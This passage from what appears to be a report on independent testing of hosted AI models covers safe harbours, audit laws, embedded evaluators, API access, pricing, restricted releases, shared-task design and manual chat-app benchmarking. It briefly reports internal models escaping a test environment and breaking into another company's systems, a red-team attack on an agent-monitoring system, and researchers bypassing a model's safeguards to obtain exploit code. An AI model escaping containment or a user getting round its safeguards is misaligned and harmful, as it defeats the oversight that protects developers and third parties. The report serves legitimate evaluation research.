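On one of two possible readings, the proposed text would let a researcher use a script to run a benchmark in the chat window. It defines the scope as "Investigation into behavior of the AI system", which on its face includes counting how many science questions a model gets right. It would also waive the company's terms of use for research under the policy, including the anti-automation clause.

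The rest of the paper suggests a narrower scope. It defines the research to be protected as good-faith work on security flaws, plus attempts to draw out "unwanted behavior" that a usage policy normally disallows. The promises are meant to cover work that uncovers "system flaws". A wrong chemistry answer is a flaw of a kind, but a team measuring accuracy isn't looking for anything the provider forbids. The rules about reporting vulnerabilities and keeping them confidential also make little sense for a table of scores.

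Companies would probably take the narrower reading. OpenAI's expanded promise covers "academic model safety research", so a team that tests for dangerous advice has some claim to protection, while a team that tests translation has very little, even though its test is less risky.

A company could fix this by adding one sentence to its terms that permits scripted tests up to a stated volume. The most likely reason to refuse is lost API revenue, which hardly applies to a model that has no API.

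### What companies and legislators have adopted

OpenAI added model vulnerability research and academic model safety research to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the safe harbour's scope somewhat ambiguous. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if testers disclosed what they found, but Longpre and colleagues note in an article published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that Cohere made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta protected some security research but kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith.

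In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. That finding comes from the review for the 2024 paper, so it doesn't show what had changed since then. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps developers and policymakers should take.

Legislators have mostly concentrated instead on audits by approved organisations, which American bills often call independent verification organisations. The table is based on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which covers the period to October 2026.

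| Measure | Status | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether verification organisations would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 |
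| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets the state designate verification organisations; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require assessments of very large developers every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would license verifiers and protect them from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct |

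The last of these comes closest to a legal safe harbour, but its immunity would protect only licensed verifiers. None of the provisions in the survey gives an ordinary researcher a right to test a hosted model in breach of the provider's terms. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, but this too helps only the evaluators a company engages, not someone with a personal account.

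### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

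Two trials had already taken place. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

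These assessments can cover things that no outside tester can reach, but they don't help a shared task much because they address different questions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check how a company monitors its agents, what those agents are permitted to do and whether its models are aligned. A shared task needs twenty or thirty teams to send the same items to the same model, often as a component of systems the teams have built. An embedded evaluator can't share employee access with those teams. The evaluator's findings may concern unreleased models, and the company may redact sensitive details before publication, so other groups could not repeat the work.

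Embedded evaluators could still help benchmark organisers by running a fixed set of questions for them, checking which version of a model serves the chat app, or confirming that the company deletes test questions. Running the questions would give teams scores for the plain model, though they still couldn't build their own systems on it. The companies have not committed to providing such a service.

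Kalkar and colleagues are wary of the whole arrangement, arguing that it lets developers set the purpose of independent evaluation. They report that tensions over publishing findings had already arisen, and cite research showing that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. To address part of this, Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports, at least quarterly. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it.

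### Who is left out

Permission to test is of little use to a group that can't pay for testing or keep it going. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each one and who controlled its computing power, data, funding and model access. Two projects had African control of both design and resources: a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a project at two South African universities. They rated only these two as highly independent. Projects with African-led design but without African control of resources received a partial rating at most. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to rerun a test.

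Several of the projects depended on short-term donations. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, used credits from two providers, and IrokoBench used five time-limited sources. None of the five benchmarking projects documented computing access beyond its current work, so none had secured the means to test the next generation of models.

Government institutes face this problem too. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, and found that the leading institutes ran the models each time. For the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, the exercise's lead ran them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national income can't be the whole explanation, and the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger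 role. In the 2025 test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could translate and check the Kiswahili material, but the scoring system belonged to another institute, and no Indian institute took part.

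## Missing APIs, prices and restricted releases, and how shared tasks respond

A model can be missing from a benchmark even though no contract term forbids testing it. Its developer may offer it only in an app, with no API for a test harness to call. If there is an API, it may cost more than the testers can afford, or the developer may open it only to customers it has chosen. More funding solves the price problem but does little about the other two, where testers depend on when the company releases an API or whether it grants them access.

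### Systems without an API

In the summer of 2025, the systems that AI companies advertised as their best at mathematics were also among the hardest to test. xAI offered an API for the standard version of Grok 4 but not for Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel and then check one another's answers. In August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in its app without an API. OpenAI launched GPT-5 Pro in ChatGPT the same month and added it to its API in October.

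xAI's most striking result came from the version that outsiders couldn't run by program. The company reported that Grok 4 Heavy had scored 62% on the 2025 USAMO, a proof-writing competition for American high-school students, and its own staff had marked the proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but did not edit, warns that companies' graders may use different rubrics and different standards for partial credit. MathArena, a project that has people mark proofs without knowing which model wrote them, could test only the standard Grok 4. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, that version scored 12%, or 21% with a prompt that xAI had used in training.

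The 12% is weak evidence about Grok 4 Heavy because it is unclear how well MathArena's method imitated that system. The standard model generated 32 answers, compared them in pairs and kept the winner of each pair until one was left. Epoch AI thought this should roughly approximate the Heavy version, and xAI had itself suggested taking the best of several standard answers. The approximation seems reasonable, but nobody outside xAI could easily check it by running both systems on the same problems. A tournament can also only pick an existing answer, while agents that check one another's work might repair a flawed proof.

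Even testers who can use the app may not get the system that made the news. Epoch AI tested Deep Think by hand, and *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the public version was a "variation" of the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

In December 2025 Google released a successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, to people who paid $250 a month, as 9to5Google (2025) reported. The ARC Prize Foundation verified one of its launch scores, 45.1% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Google must have arranged some access for the foundation, because Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says the system first became available through the company's API in a later release, and then only to selected researchers, engineers and enterprises. Other scores had no outside check. Google's evaluation notes explain that the company computed Deep Think's result on Humanity's Last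 Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but took the result for Gemini 3 Pro from a leaderboard run by the company Scale AI, so the difference between the two scores may reflect how each model was tested as well as the models themselves.

Meta took a similar route in April 2026 with Muse Spark, its first major model whose weights it did not release. At launch, Meta offered the API only as a "private preview" to select partners, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the Intelligence Index, the testing firm's combined score from about ten benchmarks. That score put the model in the firm's top five. Artificial Analysis could run the test because Meta had given it early access, but other testers had no API through which to repeat it.

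Price was probably not the obstacle. Muse Spark generated 58 million output tokens for the index. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Meta opened a paid API in July for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, at $4.25 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output would have cost about $250. But the new API was a preview for customers in the United States, with a waiting list, so a European university still couldn't count on getting access.

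Early access for a chosen tester is better than no outside test, but the company decides who gets it and when. If the ARC Prize Foundation tests a model before release, it publishes the score no later than 30 days after the public release, and sponsors can't impose a longer embargo. This stops a company from releasing a model and keeping a bad score secret, but it doesn't cover a model that the company decides not to release because of its score.

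Leaderboards have had to accommodate models that lack a public API. In November 2026, the charts in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* still included the label "No publicly available API".

### What a run costs

Most providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-letter answer, and the tester pays for all of them. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an earlier article from DeepLearning.AI, described the expense as a difficulty for startups and academic labs.

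Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its previous best public model, Claude Opus 4.8. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,200, the most that Artificial Analysis (2026) had seen for any model. The Decoder reported that the firm's complete index cost $9,940 to run on Fable 5 and $4,970 on Opus 4.8.

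Suppose a university team wants to run Humanity's Last Exam five times on each of six systems, which makes 30 runs. At Fable 5's cost, the bill is $66,000. Most systems are cheaper, though. A week after the launch, Artificial Analysis published average costs per task on a revised index: $3.25 for Fable 5, $0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. If the same ratios held on Humanity's Last Exam, the team would face roughly these sums:

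| Test and system | One run | 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all at Fable 5's cost | $2,200 | $66,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all at GPT-5.5's cost | $670 | $20,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all at DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost | $27 | $800 |
| Full Intelligence Index, all at Fable 5's cost | $9,940 | $298,000 |
| ARC Prize evaluation at the spending cap | $10,000 | $300,000 |

A realistic set of systems would mix expensive and moderately priced ones. Artificial Analysis put the other leading closed models at 20 to 45 times DeepSeek's cost per task. Running Fable 5 and five models in that range would cost the team between about $25,000 and $41,000 for all 30 runs. This estimate is rough because the ratio between two models' costs changes with the kind of task. It also leaves out staff time, failed runs and the trial runs that a new harness needs.

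The team could save most of this money by running the exam only once. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If this variation is independent across questions, it adds a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n to the score, where n is the number of questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions, that is at most one percentage point for a single run and less than half a point for the average of five. For the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the limits are 3.6 points and 1.6 points. A team with a small budget should therefore run the large test once, for about $5,000 to $8,000 on the mixed field, and repeat only small tests. Repeats don't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

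The ARC Prize Foundation caps its own evaluations at $10,000 per run and bases each score on a single run. The cap protects the small nonprofit's finances, but a system that needs more than $10,000 to solve the puzzles can't get a verified score. The foundation also sometimes leaves out a model's higher reasoning levels because long requests time out and retries fail, and it explains these omissions.

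The foundation also requires commercial APIs on its verified leaderboard to belong to companies with more than $10 million in gross revenue a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers has to make its model work on ordinary tasks and can't tune it only for the benchmark. The rule plausibly guards against startups that want one high score, but it also limits honest small companies to a community leaderboard, where the foundation doesn't verify scores by default. A small developer that releases its weights has a better chance of verification, because the foundation can run an open model through another public provider if it selects the model for testing.

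Prices can also change in the middle of a project. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google opened the model to paying developers on November 10, 2026, at starting prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that both prices were due to double on December 1. A shared-task team that tuned its system in November and ran the test set in December would have paid twice as much per token for the test run.

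### Models that only chosen customers can use

Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity defenders in late October. About two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. That wait is a minor nuisance for a standing leaderboard, but a shared task may have a test phase of only one week, so its organisers would have had to leave the model out.

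Claude Mythos 5 was a longer-lasting case. Anthropic launched it on the same day as Fable 5, with the same underlying model and at the same token price. But Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that no independent benchmark organisation could evaluate Mythos 5.

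Outsiders could still learn something about Mythos 5 by testing Fable 5, its public counterpart. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards that hand a request to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed effectively the same. A Fable 5 score on ordinary office work is therefore a fair guide to Mythos 5. A Fable 5 score on cyberattack tasks is not, because Anthropic's classifiers kept the model from making any progress on them. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of its cyberattack abilities, so the public had to rely on the company's own tests of them.

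There is a good argument for the restriction. To measure how well a model attacks computers, a benchmark organiser needs one that will carry out attacks, and Anthropic can't give that to everyone who claims to be a tester. It could still give access to a few benchmark organisations, as it does to cyber defenders.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its launch. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

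The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the demonstration code. This is Anthropic's account of a dispute in which it had a large commercial interest. Other testers can check the claim about Kimi K2.7 on their own machines, but not the claim about Fable 5.

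The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, after almost 19 days.

During that time the model stayed at the top of a public ranking. On June 16, Artificial Analysis released its revised index with Fable 5 in first place at 60 points, marked as "currently unavailable", and Opus 4.8 as the best available model, at 56. The firm had published a score of 64.9 for Fable 5 on launch day, but the revision replaced or upgraded several tests, so the 60 was a new score. A rival group that doubted it could not have rerun any of the questions on the model. If Artificial Analysis had published every answer, others could have marked them again, but that would have tested only the scoring.

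The restored Fable 5 also differed slightly from the June model. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique that Amazon reported, and warned that it would also flag more harmless coding requests. Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the re-released model scored 54.8% on the company's software-engineering test, about ten points below the June result. The model's score on a test of agents doing professional services work hardly changed. Nobody could repeat the June software score for almost three weeks, and afterwards a tester using the same model name would probably have got a different result.

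Subscribers had even less continuous access. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its monthly plans until June 22 and then charge usage credits for it. After the suspension, it included the model for up to half of each subscriber's weekly limit until July 7, then charged credits. A team with a subscription but no API budget could therefore use the model for only three days in June and a week in July.

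Shared-task organisers can partly protect themselves by collecting a hosted model's answers on the first day of the test phase and naming a substitute in advance, but they can do little about an order that depends on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American team could have kept working on June 13 while a Canadian team in the same competition lost access.

### Specialist tools sold by subscription

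Law firms and hospitals often use products that combine a language model with a private library of cases or medical literature. The vendors sell these to professionals, sometimes without an API, and an academic tester may not qualify as a customer.

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford wrote about 200 legal questions to test legal research tools, and registered their plan before collecting results. Thomson Reuters at first refused them access to AI-Assisted Research, the tool in its Westlaw database, so they tested another of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. After they published a first version of the study, the company gave them access to the Westlaw tool. The Westlaw tool gave false or unsupported answers about 33% of the time, roughly twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI and of the rival Lexis+ AI.

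The substitute had therefore made the product that the researchers originally wanted to test look much better than it was. This case shows why organisers shouldn't fill a gap in a table with a related product from the same company. There is no evidence that Thomson Reuters refused access because it expected a bad result, and one case can't establish that vendors generally hide their weakest products. Publication also seems to have secured access after polite requests had failed.

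Medicine has a similar problem. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models on 1,000 items from two larger benchmarks. The general models did better. This result is useful because vendors often present clinical tools as more reliable. However, benchmark questions that include all the necessary information may favour general models, since clinical tools are meant to help doctors find and check evidence. A vendor that thinks the comparison is unfair could give testers an API and let them run more realistic cases.

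Specialist tools have almost no open-weight alternatives. A researcher can download a general model, but a legal product's value lies largely in a licensed database that nobody outside the company can copy.

### Separate tracks and fixed lists of models

Shared tasks have dealt with unequal access for longer than leaderboards have, because their participants range from large companies to individual students. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, groups systems by the resources their builders were allowed to use. Its 2024 general translation task had a constrained track limited to specified data and pretrained models, an open track limited to publicly available resources, and a closed track without such limits. In 2025, the constrained track required openly available models with at most 20 billion parameters.

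Within the constrained track, a better score is more likely to come from a better method, since nobody can win by renting a stronger model. However, the best constrained system may translate much worse than the best system a reader could use. An unconstrained ranking shows which system translates best, but not whether its score came from a clever idea or a large budget.

Eval4NLP's *Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics* (2023) set much tighter rules. Teams had to get a language model to grade translations and summaries without a correct, human-written version for comparison. They could use only six named open-weight models and could not fine-tune them (train them further), so they could improve little besides the prompt and the way they extracted a score from the model.

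The organisers wanted reproducible results. They noticed that much research on automatic grading used ChatGPT and GPT-4, while few people tested open models for it. They also tried to include teams with modest hardware. Three of the six listed models came in a compressed version that needs less memory, and models above and below 25 billion parameters competed in separate tracks.

A fixed list of models also helps prevent contamination. Eval4NLP took its test texts from Wikipedia pages created after July 15, 2023, and excluded newer versions of one model family because they might have trained on recent Wikipedia articles. Organisers have less control over contamination with a hosted model, because the provider may replace it during the competition without publishing what the new version trained on.

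Eval4NLP gave up any claim about the strongest models of its time, since a prompt that works well on a compressed 13-billion-parameter model may be useless or even harmful on a much stronger one. Lists of models also age quickly. The organisers were still adding models in late August, less than a month before the test phase began, and today all six are of historical interest only. Their scores can still be used to check the method, though, because anyone who kept the files can rerun the whole competition.

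### Collecting the outputs centrally

WMT's organisers also gather translations from systems that nobody entered. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that they collected output from eight large language models and four online translation services for the 2024 task. In 2025, they added 24 of the 60 evaluated systems this way.

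This lets a university team compare its system with the leading commercial models without paying for them. All of the hosted models get the same source texts at about the same time, and the organisers can give each the same instructions. Professional translators then judge the hosted and submitted output together. This was important in 2024 because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no team had submitted, was among the best systems for most language pairs. Leaving it out would have made the participants' systems look stronger relative to the best available than they were.

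The comparison is still uneven. Participants spend weeks adapting their systems to the task, while a hosted model typically gets one general prompt that its developer had no chance to improve. The results therefore show how good the model is when a competent user simply asks for a translation, not how good it could be with the effort a participating team put in. Teams that want to build on the model still have to pay for it. Central collection also moves the cost to the organisers, who can spread it over all participants but have to choose which models to include. If a system has no API, they have to collect its translations by hand or leave it out.

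If the organisers publish the translations, other researchers can apply new scoring methods to them long after the provider has withdrawn the model, which they couldn't do with a leaderboard that keeps only the final scores.

### Submitting software instead of answers

In some shared tasks, teams submit a working program and the organisers run it. Webis' *Agent in the Loop*, announced in October 2026, does this through the TIRA platform. Participants build agents that read the papers from a research competition and summarise what the teams did. TIRA runs each agent in a sandbox on a virtual machine, without giving participants direct access to the test data. The organisers provide the language models.

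Because every team has access to the same models, none can win by buying a better one, and the organisers can rerun the agents later if they keep both the software and the models. The secrecy also matters here because the test papers come from competitions that haven't yet published their results, so neither the participants nor the models should have seen them.

Participants can no longer freely choose a model or see what went wrong on the test items. A research group whose idea depends on a particular hosted model can't try it unless the organisers offer that model. The organisers have to supply enough computing power for every submission, which limits the number of runs and the size of the models.

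The ARC Prize Foundation makes a different compromise for outside teams that want a verified score. Their programs may use the internet and call hosted models, but the full solution must be open source and cost no more than $10,000 to run. The foundation reimburses up to $2,500 for a newly verified high score, so a team that spends the maximum may still have to pay $7,500 itself. The foundation accepts a score only if results on public and hidden tasks are close. For ARC-AGI-2, they may differ by at most three percentage points.

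That agreement check can catch a program that has memorised the public puzzles. But if the provider withdraws the hosted model a month later, the open-source code is still available but no longer reproduces the score. Webis' arrangement protects better against this, though it offers less choice.

### Leaving hosted models out altogether

Organisers could avoid almost all of these problems if every shared task adopted Eval4NLP's basic rule and tested only open-weight models. Nobody could suspend a participant's account or withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. Costs would fall too. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points below Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and cost about four cents a task.

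The usual objection to open-weight models, that they are worse, had weakened by late 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on December 3 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A quick shared task takes about as long. Eval4NLP, for example, announced its task on August 2, 2023, and held its workshop on November 1. The best hosted models at the start of a task may well have successors by the time the overview paper appears.

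However, an open-weight model that is three months behind when the task begins is about six months behind when the results come out, if closed models keep improving at the same rate. Raschka's figure also comes from combined benchmark scores, so the gap may be much larger for a particular language or skill. He could calculate it only because Artificial Analysis also tests closed models. If every benchmark left them out, nobody outside the companies would know how large the gap was.

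Open weights don't guarantee cheap or uniform testing either. The strongest open models are too large for the computers in many university departments, so teams pay hosting companies to run them, and Epoch AI found that the same model can score differently on different hosts. Organisers would need to name a host or run the model themselves. The rule also depends on companies continuing to release the weights of strong models. Meta did so for years with its Llama series but did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

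The proposal to require open-weight models makes sense if the organisers are comparing prompts, retrieval methods or training techniques, since they lose little and get results that others can repeat. But if they want to know whether the chatbot that people actually use gives safe medical advice, they can't find out by testing another model because it is easier to download.

Many tasks have both aims, and an arrangement close to WMT's is probably best for them. Teams would compete on open-weight models. The organisers would run a few hosted models once, publish every answer with the date, and list the scores, unranked, beside the main ranking. Readers could then see how far the winning method is from the best commercial system, and a later suspension or price rise would not affect who won.

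## Collecting answers by hand or through a browser

Some models have no API, and some researchers want to test the chat app itself. In both cases, researchers have to enter their questions through the app. They can paste them in by hand, which is slow but mostly within the terms of service, or have a program operate the browser, which is much faster but often breaks those terms.

### The first ChatGPT studies

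OpenAI released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and did not offer an API for it until March 2023. Researchers who wanted results before then had to use the website, and often put many test items into one conversation.

*Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (2023) tested the ChatGPT version of January 30, 2023, on judging personality, sentiment and suicide risk from text. The researchers split their examples into groups of 25 and opened a new conversation for each group. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) used 300 items for each task in each language, split into 20 blocks of 15. For each block, the researchers opened a new chat, pasted in a prompt and the items, and copied the answers into a text file. They then sent a subset of 75 items three times. They first used the website because there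 was no API, and kept using it because most people used ChatGPT that way.

The blocks probably saved labour, since 300 items would otherwise have needed 300 chats for every task and language. But when a model receives 15 items together, one answer may influence the next. The problem is worse if the same conversation continues across prompts. *ChatGPT* (2023), a February evaluation on a range of language tasks, did not use a new conversation for each prompt, so earlier questions and answers could affect later ones.

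Shared chats also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If answers within a chat have a correlation of ρ, then n items in chats of m items each are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. For illustration, a guessed correlation of 0.1 would make 300 items in chats of 15 equivalent to 125 independent items.

### From a fresh chat to a score

It is safer to give each item its own chat, as Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) did for *Plausibility as Failure*. They put 23 prompts to four chatbots over three rounds. One team member collected all the answers and hid the chatbots' names from the people who judged them. Errors can enter at every step of this kind of work:

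1. The tester opens a fresh chat. This removes the last question from the conversation, but the provider may still use what it knows about the account. Oliveira and colleagues wanted to work without logging in, which Gemini did not allow, so they created a throwaway account for it. They had also planned to test without web browsing. Gemini had no way to switch it off, so they made sure that browsing was on in all four chatbots.
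2. The tester pastes in the question. It's easy to skip an item or select the wrong model in the menu. Pasting can also damage a formula, for instance by turning 2³ into 23.
3. The tester waits for the answer. The app may stop halfway or reach a message limit, so the team needs a rule about retries before it starts. Someone who retries only when an answer looks odd will probably raise the score.
4. The tester copies the answer out. In their first round, Oliveira and colleagues made a mistake when pasting the chatbots' citations into the evaluators' materials, and had to drop the whole category of credibility and citations from that round.
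5. Someone grades the answer. In the affective computing study, ChatGPT often replied that it had too little information unless the researchers asked it to guess. They also had to specify an exact output format, because otherwise the answers were hard to collect. *(Chat)GPT v BERT* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 both through the API and on the website, warns that manual processing may bias results through the way people interpret answers. Graders also get tired. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass.

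### Deep Think on FrontierMath

In 2025, Epoch AI used a much stricter version of this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had no API. Google commissioned the work, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. It tested the model on FrontierMath, its own benchmark of 350 mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. Problems in Tiers 1–3 range from advanced undergraduate to early-career research level, and Tier 4 contains 50 exceptionally hard problems.

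Four evaluators entered all 350 problems into Gemini over several days. The group had first tested their prompt on public sample problems to make sure that asking for the answer as Python code did not lower performance. For each problem, the evaluator saved the full response and the code, and took a screenshot to prove that Deep Think mode was on. A colleague checked the screenshots. The evaluators also set Gemini not to store the conversations or use them for training, since nearly all the problems are private.

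Deep Think sometimes gave no response, so the evaluators tried each problem up to ten times and accepted the first response they got. They never got a response to nine of the problems. This rule is fair because it doesn't depend on whether the response was right, but the resulting score reflects Deep Think's performance for a user willing to retry up to ten times.

Another 19 responses had format problems. Ten lacked the requested code. Six contained two nearly identical pieces of code, and the evaluators could not copy working code out of the app. Two gave the wrong type of mathematical object, and one used the wrong function name. Nine of the 19 clearly contained the right answer, so Epoch AI marked them correct. The final scores were 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4. Without the corrections, they would have been about 26% and 8%.

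The corrections were reasonable, because the group had asked for Python just for its own convenience. But a three-point change could alter a ranking, so a shared benchmark would need to treat every model's format errors this leniently. The group said it would grade other chat-only models by the same standard.

### Six problems on each run

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared Deep Think with two other systems that were available only through a web app, GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy. Epoch AI entered the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems with a simple prompt and graded the results by hand. GPT-5 Pro solved six, Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer.

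OpenAI then released an API for GPT-5 Pro, so Epoch AI ran the problems again through its usual harness. GPT-5 Pro again solved six problems, four of which it had also solved in the app, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs.

A single run is therefore a poor guide to which problems a model can solve, and not a very good guide to its total. If GPT-5 Pro always solved the four shared problems and had an even chance on each of the other four, it would average six. But in about 31% of runs it would solve five or fewer and lose its lead over Deep Think. Epoch AI rightly called that lead statistically insignificant.

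The equal scores do not show that the app and the API perform equally well. In the app, GPT-5 Pro had web search and code execution and got a simple prompt. The API run used the group's usual harness, which has its own instructions, a Python tool and a tool for submitting answers. One of these differences could have helped the API run while another hurt it. With one run each on 48 problems, even a fairly large effect could easily go unnoticed. A proper test would send identical prompts to the app and the API several times, as Wang and colleagues did with other models.

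Evaluators sometimes have to test a model by hand even when it has an API. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing GPT-5.2 Pro manually on the ChatGPT website because API requests kept timing out. The model solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### How many items a team can afford

If a model answers a share p of a random sample of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To halve the margin, a team needs four times as many questions.

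The table shows this calculation for a model with 80% accuracy. The largest item count, 28,659, is Wang and colleagues' total for six well-known benchmarks, and 858 is the size of the shortened set they used instead. They limited their browser program to 150 queries in three hours to avoid overloading the providers. The third column assumes that pace around the clock, and the last column assumes that a person needs two minutes per item.

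| Items | Margin of error | Time by browser program | Time by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 11 points | 1 hour | under 2 hours |
| 858 | 2.7 points | 17 hours | 29 hours |
| 28,659 | 0.5 points | 24 days | 955 hours |

Fifty items are enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but too few to rank good models. When a team compares two models, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the margin on one model's score if the errors are independent, or nearly 16 points for 50 items. It is usually somewhat smaller when both models answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

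A provider may update its app at any time during the 24-day run of the full set, and the early and late answers would then come from different systems. Repeating every question five times, as Wang and colleagues did with their shorter set, would take about four months.

Collecting answers through an API is much faster. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024), a study of hiring bias, asked GPT-3.5 to rate fictitious job applicants in 34,560 prompts. The run took about eight hours in June 2023 and would have taken 29 days at the browser program's pace. The API also let Lippens use a dated snapshot of the model and send each prompt without the model having access to earlier ones.

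### Shortening the benchmark

The 858 items come from metabench, a distilled benchmark (a small set of questions chosen to stand in for a much larger one). In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used the answers of more than 5,000 language models to the six benchmarks, which contain 28,632 items by the paper's count. Many items gave nearly the same information, so the researchers could discard over 97% of them.

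Metabench selects questions using item response theory, which school examiners also use. In the theory's common form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β)). Here θ is the model's ability, β rises with the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that almost every model gets right gives little information about a model's ability. As Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) explain in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, metabench divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the most informative question for each band. A second fitted formula then converts a model's answers into an estimate of its full score.

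This estimate had a typical error of 0.58 percentage points for the total score and 1.24 for a single benchmark. A random sample of 858 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points at 80% accuracy, so distillation cut the error on the total by more than half. But a team has to use the conversion formula to get this benefit, because the 858 items are not a random sample and the plain percentage correct on them does not estimate the score on the full set.

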